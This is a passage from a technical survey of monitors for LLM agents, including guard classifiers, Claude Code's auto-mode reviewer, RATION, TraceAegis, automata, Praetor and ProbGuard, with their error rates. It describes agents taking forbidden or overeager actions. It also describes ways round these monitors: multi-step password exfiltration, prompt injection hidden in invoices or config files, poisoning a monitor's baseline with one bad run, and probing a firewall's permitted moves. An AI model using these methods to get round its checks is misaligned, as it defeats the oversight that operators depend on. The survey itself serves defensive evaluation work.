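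Zhang and colleagues then added a guard. It received the request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full arguments, the tool's specification and notes on the tool's effects, but not the skill text or the agent's reasoning. If the guard blocked an action, the run ended. The table gives results for one model, Qwen3-30B, with skills. An unsafe run is one in which the agent received a harmful request and carried out at least one forbidden action.

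| Test | Unsafe runs, no guard | Unsafe runs, guard | Benign tasks done, no guard | Benign tasks done, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks (SafeAgentBench) | 86.7% | 44.0% | 70.3% | 67.6% |
| Online tools (AgentHarm) | 30.7% | 6.9% | 79.0% | 71.9% |
| Computer use (LPS-Bench) | 66.2% | 20.0% | 60.0% | 52.3% |

The guard helped, but it missed forbidden actions in nearly half of the harmful household runs. On the computer-use test, agents completed the harmful goal in only 3.1% of guarded runs but took at least one forbidden action in 20.0%. In most of those runs, the agent did something forbidden before it failed or the guard stopped it. A test that counted only completed attacks would have missed these runs and made the guard look more effective than it was.

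### Adding the state of the screen

Some agents operate a desktop by clicking and typing. An action such as "click at (412, 230)" can't be interpreted without seeing the screen. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's *OSGuard* (2026), the guard receives the request, a screenshot, a structured list of what is on the screen and the proposed action, but not any earlier steps. It labels the action as allowed, unrelated to the task but harmless, or unsafe.

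The best guard tested, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It made no mistakes on ordinary steps from standard tasks, but did much worse on actions from tasks whose surroundings the researchers had changed to create a hazard. In one such task, the user asks to clear the YouTube history, and the browser also holds entries from other sites. Deleting everything would complete the task but destroy data the user never mentioned. On actions from these altered tasks, no guard's F1, averaged across the three labels, exceeded 0.48. People had labelled the actions using only what the guard received, so missing information about earlier steps can't explain these errors.

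Judging single actions well also did little to make whole runs safer. In 45 tasks with hazards, an agent without a guard finished 62.2% safely and 37.8% unsafely. With the Gemini guard, which allowed two retries after a block, safe completions stayed at 62.2% and unsafe ones fell to 33.3%. The guard made one unsafe run safe and halted another unsafe one, but it also halted a run that had been safe without it.

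### Limits on calls and quantities

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the judging with checks against explicit limits. Before the run, a language model extracts these limits from the request, such as a permitted recipient, a maximum of $200 per transfer or a total of three emails. An ordinary program then blocks any call that breaks a limit.

RATION also sets implicit limits from past runs. It groups earlier requests into categories, records which tools benign runs in each category used, and blocks calls to any other tool. It also records three quantities: total tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party, and the amount of text the model processed. The threshold for each quantity is its 95th percentile among benign runs in the category. If new runs resemble old ones, about 5% of benign runs will exceed each threshold, so between 5% and 15% will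 exceed at least one.

When a run passes an implicit threshold, the program asks the agent to reconsider and raises that threshold by half. After k interventions the limit is

Lₖ = L₀ × 1.5ᵏ

A starting limit of 20 calls rises to 30, 45, 67.5 and then 101.25, so an agent that insists on making 100 calls gets four warnings and then makes them. Implicit thresholds therefore only slow a run down, and how useful they are depends on whether the agent changes its mind when warned. An explicit limit in the request does not rise, however many times the agent tries to exceed it.

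On DTap, a large benchmark covering 14 domains, the share of successful attacks fell from 38.7% to 16.5%, and agents completed slightly more of the users' tasks under attack. On AgentDyn, a set of open-ended tasks, most of the protection came from the explicit limits, which are based on the user's own words and reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. The limits based on past runs reduced them further. The list of permitted tools lowered the share to 5.9%, and the behavioural thresholds lowered it to 1.4%, though the thresholds also reduced task completion under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%.

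Du and colleagues set the limits using runs on the benchmarks they tested on, excluding the test requests. A company's past runs would be a less suitable sample if its tasks changed more than a benchmark's. If a request fits no known category, RATION permits every tool and applies the highest thresholds of any category. These loose limits avoid interrupting new work, but they weaken the check on unfamiliar tasks, where past runs are least informative.

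### Action reviewers in coding agents

In the "auto mode" of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier decides whether risky actions may run, instead of the user. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, read-only tools, actions covered by the user's own rules and file edits inside the project folder skip this classifier, while a language model reviews shell commands and calls to outside services. Sunglasses, a website on AI security, adds that the reviewer gets the user's request and the action, but not the agent's own messages or the results of its tools. A planted instruction therefore can't reach the reviewer through those channels.

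The blog gu-log (2026) reports the error rates that Anthropic published in March 2026.

| Actions tested | Error | First stage | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full pipeline removes most false alarms but lets through more of the harmful actions. This trade-off is understandable because false alarms accumulate over a run. If errors were independent, a run of 20 harmless calls would have an 83% chance of at least one false alarm at a per-call rate of 8.5%, but only an 8% chance at 0.4%. The 17% figure is uncertain because it represents about nine of 52 actions, which gives a conventional 95% interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

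An outside stress test found much higher error rates. According to BestHub, Claude Code performed four kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old code branches and restarting services, under instructions that varied in how specific they were and how much damage a mistake could do. The classifier and its surrounding rules missed 115 of 142 bad actions (81.0%) and stopped 22 of 111 good ones (19.8%). A language model labelled the actions, with some human checking, so the labels also reflect a judgment about what vague instructions had authorised. The classifier missed 70.3% of the bad actions among the 160 it reviewed. These percentages imply that 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, so catching them would require changing the rules about which calls skip review.

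*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports later results from yet another mix of actions. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers worked through permission prompts, one of which had been replaced by a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence that the classifier catches obvious dangers better than tired people approving prompts by hand. It is weaker evidence about how the classifier handles the vague instructions in the stress test, and Anthropic gave no new false-positive rate for ordinary traffic.

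In a separate exercise, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding runs. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work. This context matters because sending code to a private team repository can be routine, while sending the same code to a public one is a leak. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a set it had withheld.

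Anthropic also reports that none of 72 prompt injection scenarios, each tried ten times, succeeded against its current models in auto mode. But the average success rate was only 0.09% without the classifier, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves, and we can learn little from this test about what the classifier added.

### Does a prompted judge have a baseline?

A judge such as AlignmentCheck needs a standard for what is normal, which it gets from the prompt, the request and the model's training. It doesn't need labelled failures or past runs from the operator, so it has no baseline in the narrow sense of a stored sample of runs.

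The prompt for AgentTrust's judge lists reading project files, running tests and standard development tasks as safe, and the model has to decide which tasks are "standard". Yang found that DeepSeek-V3 often flagged routine but less typical commands, such as copying files to a company's staging server, which is used to test software before release. Yang attributes these errors to missing context about the project, which an engineer at the company would have.

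Models also judge the same evidence by different standards. In Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan's test, GPT 5.1 recognised 37% of the unrelated actions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised 67%. Results also depend on the procedure around the model. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the guard DeAction was 84% accurate on the benchmark it was built for, but 58% accurate on OSGuard. It found only 21% of the unsafe actions on OSGuard, compared with 48% for a plain prompt.

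Older evidence suggests that the way a case is presented also affects the verdict. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) showed models such as GPT-4o 328 risky agent runs in two forms. The models recognised more than 98% of the risks from a short abstract description, but only 60.3% to 88.4% from the actual record of tool calls. The researchers suggest that safety training relied mostly on conversations, not agent runs. If so, agent logs are unfamiliar to the judge, even when it can recognise the same danger in a description.

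Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *TraceSafe*, tested guardrails on runs with several tool calls. According to ai-paper-delta's *TraceSafe*, they altered chosen steps in normal runs to introduce risks, producing more than 1,000 cases of 12 types, from prompt injection to mismatched tool interfaces. copilot-autogent's *Your Guardrails Can't Read JSON* reports that guards' performance had a correlation of 0.79 with their skill at reasoning about structured data, but only 0.05 with their resistance to jailbreaks, prompts that talk a model out of its safety rules. Correlations across models can't establish the cause, but the gap is large enough to make conversational safety scores a bad basis for choosing an agent guard, since a guard that scores well on harmful conversation may still judge tool calls poorly.

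A prompted judge's verdicts therefore depend on a standard that the operator did not collect and can't easily inspect, though this doesn't imply that the judge computes a probability like Q(τ). An advantage over a pooled baseline is that the judge won't start to treat table exports by support agents as normal if a company's data team grows. But somebody has to specify in the judge's input that the data team may export tables.

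Trained guards learn what counts as normal from labelled examples. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train a guard that judges tool calls before they run. *StepGuard* (2026) uses synthetic examples because real unsafe runs are too rare. It pairs each unsafe run with safe alternatives that share the same steps up to the first unsafe action. The table compares these ways of defining normal behaviour.

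| Monitor | What defines normal | What the operator can change |
|---|---|---|
| AgentTrust rules | The author's policy | Rules and the default verdict |
| AlignmentCheck and OSGuard's prompted guards | The request, the prompt and the model's training | The prompt or the model |
| RATION | The request and past benign runs | The sample of runs and the percentile |
| Claude Code's reviewer | Anthropic's policy, user settings and the model's training | Trusted locations, blocks and exceptions |
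| ToolSafe and StepGuard | Labelled steps | The examples and their labels |

The settings can matter as much as the model. According to gu-log, Claude Code's reviewer treats only the current code repository as internal by default. A company that keeps its files in a cloud store must list that store as internal too, or ordinary uploads will look like transfers to an outside party.

### Harmless steps that are harmful together

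A classifier that receives only the current call can't distinguish two runs in which that call is identical.

| Step | Action | Innocent reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the settings file, which contains a password | The program can't connect |
| 2 | Convert the text to base64, a common encoding | Many tools require it |
| 3 | Upload the result to an outside server | Developers often share logs this way |

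An agent can steal a password through a series of calls. Suppose the third call, viewed alone, looks the same in 1,000 legitimate runs and 10 thefts. A classifier that sees only that call must either block it, which catches the 10 thefts but raises 1,000 false alarms, or allow it and miss every theft. A better model can't help, because the information that distinguishes the thefts is in the earlier calls. Repetition creates a similar problem, as in Du and colleagues' example of a planted log entry that makes an agent restart a service again and again. Each restart is permitted, but together they keep the service offline.

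One remedy is to keep a history of the agent's actions and look for dangerous sequences. AgentTrust looks for seven, including reading secrets, encoding them and sending them out. It checks that matching steps occur in the right order and raises the risk level once enough have occurred. But Yang found that turning this component off changed no error rate on either benchmark. Both benchmarks presented actions one at a time and cleared the history between them, so the component had no sequences to detect and its value remains unmeasured.

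*SciTrace* (2026) tests this more directly with agents for scientific research. A check that considered the whole trajectory caught 63 of 80 "compositional escapes", where the danger came from the combination of steps. Detection was best in biology and medicine, at 83.3%, and worst in information science, at 64.3%. These figures measure recall, so they don't show how many sound research plans the check would interrupt. *TRACE* (2026) similarly argues that guards with a narrow view are vulnerable to attacks whose evidence is spread over many turns.

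Zhang and colleagues' guard receives at most 20 earlier steps, so if an agent reads a password at step 1 and sends it at step 22, the record no longer includes step 1. A longer record takes more computation to process, and it may contain the planted text that misled the agent, which could mislead the judge as well. Anthropic's reviewer avoids much of this risk by leaving out tool results, but it then can't trace an outside address back to the invoice that supplied it. RATION's counters avoid both problems, since a count takes little space and contains no text, but a three-step theft is too short to exceed their limits. AgentTrust's sequences cover only the combinations that Yang wrote down.

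## Workflow rules, automata and Markov chains learned from past runs

A monitor can store the sequences that occur in ordinary runs and flag everything else, rather than listing dangerous sequences as AgentTrust does. The computer scientist Stephanie Forrest and colleagues took this approach with Unix programs in 1996. A running program makes system calls, which are requests to the operating system for services such as opening a file. Forrest's group showed that short sequences of these calls characterise a program's normal behaviour, and that departures from them are a sign of attack. *Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) applies the method to agents, with tool names in place of system calls.

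Suppose the baseline contains ordinary invoice runs (search_mail → read_file → query_orders → send_email) and runs in which a user asks for a document from a shared folder (search_drive → read_file → send_email). The hidden line in an invoice then makes the agent skip the order check and forward the file (search_mail → read_file → send_email). A profile of pairs of neighbouring calls raises no alert, because search_mail → read_file occurs in the invoice runs and read_file → send_email occurs in the shared-folder runs. A profile of triples raises an alert, because no baseline run makes these three calls consecutively.

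Longer sequences need more data. Fifteen tools can form 225 pairs, 3,375 triples and 50,625 sequences of four, and a small set of past runs will lack some that good runs use. Dang measured the trade-off between stopping attacks and blocking legitimate steps in Praetor, a firewall for agents, by varying how many preceding tools its profile covered. The attacks, which opened with three harmless steps, all succeeded when the profile covered one preceding tool. With two, 45% succeeded, and with three, none did. Covering more than three made Praetor block more unfamiliar but legitimate steps, and the share of benign tasks that failed rose from 2.0% with three to 3.2% with four and 7.1% with five.

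### Levels, units and conditions

A profile of sequences also works poorly when the order of steps doesn't matter. The main example in *TraceAegis* is an agent that directs clinic patients to the right department. It looks up the valid symptom keywords, uses a second tool to find which departments treat those symptoms, and then fetches a checklist from each department. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs orthopaedics and psychiatry, in either order. The clinic has 18 departments, so there are 4,896 ordered ways to visit three of them, and no realistic baseline will contain every one.

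TraceAegis avoids this problem by giving each tool a level. A tool's starting level is its earliest position in any past run, and an algorithm then adjusts the levels until they never go backwards along a run. In the clinic, the keyword tool is on level 1, the recommendation tool on level 2 and all the department tools on level 3. TraceAegis treats tools on the same level as interchangeable. It splits each run into "execution units" with one tool per level, so a visit to orthopaedics and psychiatry becomes two units:

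keywords → recommendation → orthopaedics

keywords → recommendation → psychiatry

Both orders produce the same two units, and 18 units of this kind cover every combination of departments.

A language model then reads each unit and extracts the conditions behind it, such as "knee pain leads to orthopaedics". It merges the conditions of units that have the same tool sequence, so that knee pain and arm pain both lead to orthopaedics, and drops conditions that look like outliers. TraceAegis needs only a log of each tool's inputs, outputs and position in the run, not the agent's prompt or reasoning. The gateway between the agent and its tools can record this log.

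A new run goes through two checks. The structural check flags the run if any of its units is missing from the history. If the run passes, a language model does a semantic check, comparing the run's conditions with the stored ones. Under its prompt, two sets of conditions match if they share one similar item, and the model may ignore extra items. This lets patients mention symptoms that nobody has listed, but a planted item could also pass if it accompanies a genuine one.

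The test data cover the clinic and a corporate purchasing agent, with 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal runs for each. Half of the abnormal runs follow an unfamiliar path, and the other half follow a familiar path for the wrong reason, such as sending a patient with back pain to psychiatry. The table gives F1 scores for five language models judging the runs, first each on its own and then within TraceAegis.

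| Model | Clinic, alone | Clinic, TraceAegis | Purchasing, alone | Purchasing, TraceAegis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.666 | 0.814 | 0.512 | 0.739 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.865 | 0.948 | 0.648 | 0.936 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.670 | 0.897 | 0.543 | 0.922 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.843 | 0.942 | 0.846 | 0.906 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.850 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.932 |

In purchasing, TraceAegis caught all 150 unfamiliar paths whichever model it used. Its detection of familiar paths with the wrong conditions depended much more on the model. It caught 64 of 150 with Gemma and 130 with either GPT-OSS or DeepSeek. Without TraceAegis, GPT-OSS caught only 13. A wrong division for a purchase order is easy to overlook without examples of where such orders usually go, which the stored conditions supply.

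The reported accuracies imply that the test contained about 300 good and 300 bad runs, a far higher share of bad runs than most companies would see. DeepSeek's precision of 0.967 in the clinic corresponds to about 10 false alarms among the 300 good runs. If only 1% of runs were bad, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.23.

Most of the benefit came from the levels. In the clinic, removing the conditions lowered F1 from 0.948 to 0.892 with GPT-OSS and from 0.965 to 0.908 with DeepSeek. Removing the levels lowered it to 0.499 and 0.756, respectively. Without short units to summarise, the language model merged visits to gynaecology, gastroenterology and oncology into one muddled rule.

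The researchers also tried TraceAegis on a technology company's agent for finding software vulnerabilities, while the company's testers attacked the agent. The agent normally collects context, preprocesses it, analyses code, verifies the result by running it and then writes a report. In one attack, instructions hidden in a configuration file made the agent write its report before the verification. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 such path anomalies, a recall of 94.3%. The paper gives no false-positive rate for the company's ordinary runs. A fixed five-stage workflow also suits the method unusually well.

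### One bad run in the history

TraceAegis assumes that every run in its history is normal. Its authors also state a property called monotonicity. If R(L) is the set of relations between tools that the method extracts from a set of runs L, then

R(L₁ ∪ L₂) ⊇ R(L₁) ∪ R(L₂)

New runs can add relations but never remove them, so if a single bad run enters a clean history, all of its relations stay in the set however many clean runs follow. A monitor based on frequency would be less vulnerable, since one table export among 10,000 support runs is still rare.

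Suppose an attack that put the report (E) before the verification (D) went unnoticed and entered the history. D and E would then have occurred in both orders, so the algorithm would place them on the same level, and both orders would produce identical units. The structural check would never again flag a report written before verification. (Taken literally, the definitions even contradict monotonicity here, because the old relation, with E one level below D, has disappeared.)

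A run that starts with E does more damage. The published algorithm never puts a tool on a later level than its earliest position, and if a second tool precedes the first tool in another run, the algorithm moves the second to the same level as the first or an earlier one. One run that starts with E therefore puts all five tools on level 1. Each unit is then a single tool, and the structural check tests only whether the history contains that tool. A legitimate run could have the same effect, for example if an agent used E to open an old report before starting work. The conditions are less vulnerable to such runs because the language model has instructions to drop outliers.

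A developer can avoid this risk by writing the ordering rules instead of learning them. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) expresses such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences, and can also derive them from a single reference run. For example, a rule might require a citation at some point after every search. Bad runs can't corrupt rules written by hand, but somebody has to know the right procedure in advance. Some rules, including the citation rule, can't be enforced before the run ends, because an agent that hasn't yet cited its source may still do so.

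### State machines from observed runs

A finite-state machine, or automaton, is a set of states and permitted moves between them. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built such machines from 12 public collections of agent runs. They reduced each message to an activity, such as "search" or "edit". They then arranged all the runs in a tree, where runs with the same opening share a branch, and merged all points that followed the same activity into one state. In the run user → search → edit → search → execute, the two searches become one state, and the steps from "search" to "edit" and back form a loop.

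The finished machine has a starting state and one state per activity, for a total of 7 to 43 states in these collections. It permits a move from one activity to another if the runs contained that pair, so it is in effect a profile of pairs drawn as a graph. Cho and colleagues then removed most moves that occurred only once. This would protect the machine against a single bad run, a safeguard TraceAegis's levels lack, but it also removes rare legitimate steps.

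A baseline must be fairly large to contain every ordinary move. If each of r moves appears in a run with probability at least p, the chance that N independent runs miss at least one of them is at most

r(1 − p)ᴺ ≤ r·e⁻ᴺᵖ

A sample of N ≥ ln(r/δ)/p runs is enough to keep this chance below δ. For a machine with 51 moves, p = 1% and δ = 5%, that is 693 runs. If the rarest ordinary move occurs in only one run in 1,000, it is about 6,900.

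On average, the machines permitted at least 99.7% of the steps in new runs from the same collections, and they rejected at least 99.9% of runs whose steps the researchers had shuffled. But the share of permitted steps did no better than guessing at separating successful runs from failed ones, with an AUROC of about 0.50. This is partly because Cho and colleagues built the machines from both successful and failed runs, so the machines also permit the moves that failing agents make. The same measure perfectly separated runs of one collection from runs of another.

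A single machine built from runs of four language models on the same customer-service tasks also permitted every step that each model took. Cho and colleagues conclude that the tools, tasks and surrounding software shape the pattern of moves more than the model does. An operator might therefore be able to keep the same baseline after changing models, but a check on permitted moves could also miss the new model behaving worse.

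Loops are particularly hard for the machine to detect. If an agent in the baseline searched twice in a row, the machine permits a move from "search" back to "search", and an agent can then repeat that move a thousand times without being flagged. Praetor has a longer memory, but it too accepts any number of repetitions once the baseline contains five identical calls in a row.

Cho and colleagues used a monitor that detects loops by counting repeated cycles and distinct states. On SWE-agent, a collection of runs by a software-repair agent, it raised an alarm 32% of the way through a run on average and predicted failure with an F1 of 0.904. However, 84.3% of those runs failed, so flagging every run would have scored 0.914. A quarter of the way through a run, their features separated failing runs from successful ones with an AUROC of 0.66, better than guessing but far from reliable. Classifiers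 trained on labelled outcomes did better when given complete runs, with AUROCs of 0.80 on SWE-agent and 0.94 on telecom support.

### Guards on arguments

Checking the order of tools can't expose an attack that changes only the recipient of an email. Praetor therefore combines an automaton with limits on the arguments of each call. It derives the limits for each permitted move between states from the calls in the baseline. Each state consists of a tool and up to three tools before it, so it holds more history than the states used by Cho and colleagues.

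| Argument | What the guard accepts |
|---|---|
| Number | The observed range, widened by 5% at each end |
| Category | One of the observed values |
| Free text | Text about as close in meaning to the average past value as the most distant past value was |
| Sensitive value, such as a file path | An exact match with an observed value |

An automaton learned from 500 runs of a customer-service agent with 15 tools had 450 states and 620 moves. On average, the agent could call only 1.8 of the 15 tools from a given state. Across three structured workflows, Dang found that 2.2% of attacks succeeded with the automaton in place, 12.8% with Aegis, an unrelated firewall that checks calls one at a time, and 79.0% with no firewall. Attacks succeeded more often against a travel planner (8.6%) and a research agent (12.6%), because their runs vary more and the resulting automaton is more permissive.

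Some of this success reflects the choice of baseline. In the customer-service test, 42% of the attempted multi-step data thefts failed because the final tool never appeared in the baseline. A list of permitted tools would have stopped those as well. Dang also took the benign runs from one benchmark, ToolBench, and the attacks from another, Agent Security Bench. Cho and colleagues found that automata easily separate collections of runs, so Praetor may have blocked some attacks because they came from a different benchmark. A fairer test would run the attacks and the benign tasks in the same environment.

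Dang made 1,000 attacks by splicing data-theft steps onto harmless openings. The automaton permitted the paths of 14 of them, and the argument guards stopped all 14, though with so few cases the true failure rate could be as high as 23%. Attackers who replaced words with synonyms passed the free-text guards 18% of the time, which is why Praetor requires exact matches for sensitive values. An attacker who could send 100 test calls and see which ones Praetor blocked recovered 88% of the permitted moves, but only 1.2% of the resulting attacks succeeded. Keeping the automaton secret therefore adds little protection, which depends mostly on the guards.

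Exact matching also makes changes to the tools expensive. No move in the automaton leads to a new tool, so Praetor blocks every task that needs one until somebody updates the baseline. Suppose a company replaces three of an agent's 15 tools, or 20%, and each task needs four different tools chosen at random. The share of tasks that avoid all three replacements is

C(12, 4) / C(15, 4) = 495 / 1,365 ≈ 36%

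where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tools from n. The other 64% of tasks would fail, though the agent had done nothing wrong. Real tasks don't choose tools at random, so the loss would depend on which tools the company replaced.

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) adds the origin of each argument to the learned pattern. The invoice attack and an ordinary run may use the same tools, but in the attack the recipient's address comes from the invoice, which outsiders can write, rather than from the user's request. Agent-Sentry first classifies the pattern of calls and origins, then checks unclear cases against a list of known values from trusted sources, and sends the rest to a language model. On two benchmarks it blocked 94.3% of successful injections and allowed about 95% of benign runs. The agent itself reports where each argument came from, and a hijacked agent could supply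 false origins, so Agent-Sentry doesn't rely on these reports alone.

### The probability of staying safe

An automaton specifies which moves are allowed, while a Markov chain gives each move a probability that depends only on the current state. A monitor can use these probabilities to calculate which states a run is likely to reach. *PROBGUARD* (Wang and Wei, 2025) uses such predictions to warn of trouble before it happens.

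One example in ProbGuard is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than a set time while the stove is on. ProbGuard describes each moment using true-or-false statements called predicates: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, the time limit has passed. Each combination of true and false values is a state. ProbGuard calculates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting moves in past runs. In those runs, the robot was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times, and the stove was on at the next step in 31 of these cases, so the probability of that move is 31/184, or 16.85%.

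An expert marks the unsafe states, here the ones in which the stove is on, the agent is elsewhere and the time limit has passed. If V(s) is the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from state s, then V is 0 for unsafe states, 1 for a safely completed task, and elsewhere

V(s) = Σ P(s′ | s)·V(s′)

where the sum covers all possible next states s′.

Suppose an agent in the kitchen with the stove on finishes safely with probability 0.7 and leaves the room with probability 0.3. After leaving, it returns with probability 0.6 and stays out too long with probability 0.4. If V is the probability of eventually finishing safely, then V(kitchen) = 0.7 + 0.3·V(away) and V(away) = 0.6·V(kitchen), which gives about 0.85 for the kitchen and 0.51 for away. A monitor that intervenes when V falls below 0.7 would act when the agent left the kitchen. With a threshold of 0.9, it would act as soon as the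 agent turned on the stove.

ProbGuard relies on experts to define harm and uses past runs only to estimate how likely that harm is. Unlike a normality model, it can therefore warn about an ordinary run if such runs often end in harm. But it can't warn of a harm that the experts left out, and its estimates depend on the tasks in those past runs. If the runs mostly involved cold meals, the estimates for stove states would rest on few observations.

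Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 past runs for each task. ProbGuard either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt. Without a monitor, the unsafe and completed shares add to 100%, so each run apparently counted as one or the other. The last column shows how many runs would have been unsafe if a monitor had stopped the same share of runs at random.

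| Monitor and threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | n/a |
| Stop, 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 31.7% |
| Stop, 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 25.4% |
| Stop, 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 10.4% |
| Stop, 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 5.3% |
| Warn, 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | n/a |

Stopping runs at a threshold of 0.9 reduced unsafe outcomes by about 94%, mostly because it ended nearly every run. For every 100 tasks, it prevented 38 unsafe outcomes but also 49 completions. At the strict thresholds, it left about half as many unsafe runs as random stops would have, and at 0.3 it was barely better than stopping at random. Warning the agent worked much better, because it could then correct its plan and carry on.

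Wang and Wei also tested ProbGuard on a simulated self-driving system that doesn't use a language model. It predicted every violation. At a threshold of 0.3, its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and it raised no false alarms. At 0.5, it raised false alarms on 75% of safe drives. At 0.7, it warned up to 38.66 seconds ahead but raised a false alarm on every safe drive.

### Moves that nobody has seen

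A move with a count of zero creates a difficulty for any chain. Suppose an agent has been in a certain state 200 times and five next states are valid, but past runs contain only four of them. The raw estimate for the fifth is 0/200, which treats a possible event as impossible. Add-one smoothing pretends that each valid move occurred once more than it did:

P(s′ | s) = (n(s, s′) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

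Here n(s, s′) is the number of observed moves from s to s′, n(s) is the number of moves out of s, and k is the number of valid next states. The unseen move now has probability 1/205, or about 0.5%, and the probability of a move that occurred 120 times drops from 60% to 121/205, or about 59%.

The effect of an unsmoothed zero depends on how the monitor uses it. A normality model that scores runs by −log P gives an infinite score to any run with an unseen move, so a single harmless new move outweighs everything else in the run. With smoothing, the move adds only ln 205, or about 5.3. In ProbGuard, a zero can instead suppress a warning. If none of the 30 past runs reached an unsafe state, the unsmoothed chain has no path to one, and its estimated probability of staying safe is 1 from every state.

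Smoothing takes a weighted average of the observed frequencies and a uniform guess. In the example, the frequencies have a weight of 200/205 and the guess, one fifth for each move, has a weight of 5/205. The guess has more weight in a state with fewer visits, so an unseen move looks less strange there. Its probability would be 1/25, or 4%, after 20 visits and 1/2,005 after 2,000. This is sensible because a move's absence from a small sample is weak evidence that the move is rare.

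The result also depends on which moves count as valid. Wang and Wei use domain knowledge to exclude impossible moves, such as a car reaching its destination after a collision. Cho and colleagues spread the extra counts over every activity in the collection, so with 25 activities the unseen move would have probability 1/225. A tool added to the system after the baseline runs is on neither list, so smoothing gives it no probability until someone lists it.

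Smoothing can also overstate risk over long runs. If a simulated car running at ten control cycles per second has spent 100,000 cycles in one state without a crash, smoothing gives a crash a probability of about 1 in 100,000 per cycle, which adds up to nearly 6% over ten minutes of driving. Wang and Wei dropped smoothing for the driving tests because the simulated car stayed in the same state for more than 99.9% of cycles, so guaranteeing the accuracy of a smoothed chain would have taken an impractical number of runs. They used raw frequencies instead, which meant assuming that unseen moves can't happen.

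For the household tasks, the same guarantee of an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence would have required between 530 and about 100,000 runs, and Wang and Wei used 30. The guarantee therefore doesn't apply to the chains they tested, though the test results are evidence that small samples can be useful.

### Do agent runs fit a Markov chain?

A first-order Markov chain predicts the next step from the current state alone, so if real runs also depend on earlier steps, even unlimited data won't correct it. For example, an agent that has just encoded some text might be much more likely to upload it if the text came from a password file than if it came from an error log. If the state records only the latest tool, the chain gives both cases the same average probability of an upload, which is too low for the password file and too high for the error log.

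*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a method that fits a chain to agent runs and then tests the fit in two ways. One test compares the predicted and actual numbers of steps that successful runs take. The other asks whether the two latest states predict the next one better than the latest state alone, using the Akaike information criterion, which rewards accuracy and penalises extra parameters:

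Δ = −2(ℓ₂ − ℓ₁) + 2(k₂ − k₁)

Here ℓ₁ and ℓ₂ are the log-likelihoods of the one-state and two-state models, and k₁ and k₂ are their numbers of parameters. TraceToChain accepts the simpler model only if Δ is positive and the step counts match. When the researchers generated 15 collections of runs with a two-step memory, the step-count test accepted the wrong model for all 15, but the likelihood comparison always rejected it.

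Chains for seven agent frameworks passed both tests, but the runs were simulated. In one experiment, the researchers generated the runs from the fitted chains, so a good fit shows only that the method is consistent. They also fitted chains to half of a set of controlled runs and accurately predicted the other half. This confirms that the method can recover a chain when one exists, but not that real agents behave like one. The researchers leave tests on real runs, from the benchmarks SWE-bench and τ-bench, to future work.

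Cho and colleagues' measurements of real runs suggest that one step of memory captures much, but not all, of what helps predict the next activity. On average across five collections, knowing only how common each activity was left 2.44 bits of uncertainty about the next one, knowing the latest activity left 0.93, and knowing the seven latest left 0.73. For SWE-agent, the longer history reduced uncertainty from 1.07 bits to 0.69, which is hard to reconcile with a first-order chain over those activities.

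Developers can put more history into the state, for instance by adding a predicate that records whether the agent has read a password. But each predicate can double the number of states, so ten predicates allow up to 1,024, and 30 runs would leave most of them with little or no data. More history also doesn't guarantee better detection. When Cho and colleagues based their anomaly features on the two latest activities instead of only the latest, the average AUROC for predicting failure fell by 0.021.

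## Neural models trained on ordinary runs

Automata and Markov chains ignore what tool names mean, so search_mail differs from search_inbox as much as it differs from delete_disk. Most neural normality models instead start from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network assigns to pieces of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A call to a renamed tool then gets numbers similar to those for calls to the old one, and a plan that appears in no past run can still look ordinary if its steps resemble ordinary steps.

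These models commonly score a run in one of two ways. Reconstruction uses an autoencoder, a network with a narrow middle. Its encoder compresses a run x into a few numbers, and its decoder tries to rebuild the run from them. Developers train both halves on ordinary runs to make the rebuilt copy x̂ as accurate as possible. The anomaly score is the mean squared error

s(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / n

where n is the number of values in x. The narrow middle can't hold every detail, so the network has to rely on regularities that ordinary runs share, and a run without those regularities should come out distorted. Contrastive training instead teaches a network to place matching items close together and mismatched items far apart. The score is then a distance, for example from a plan to the request it should serve.

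### Rebuilding a run from one number

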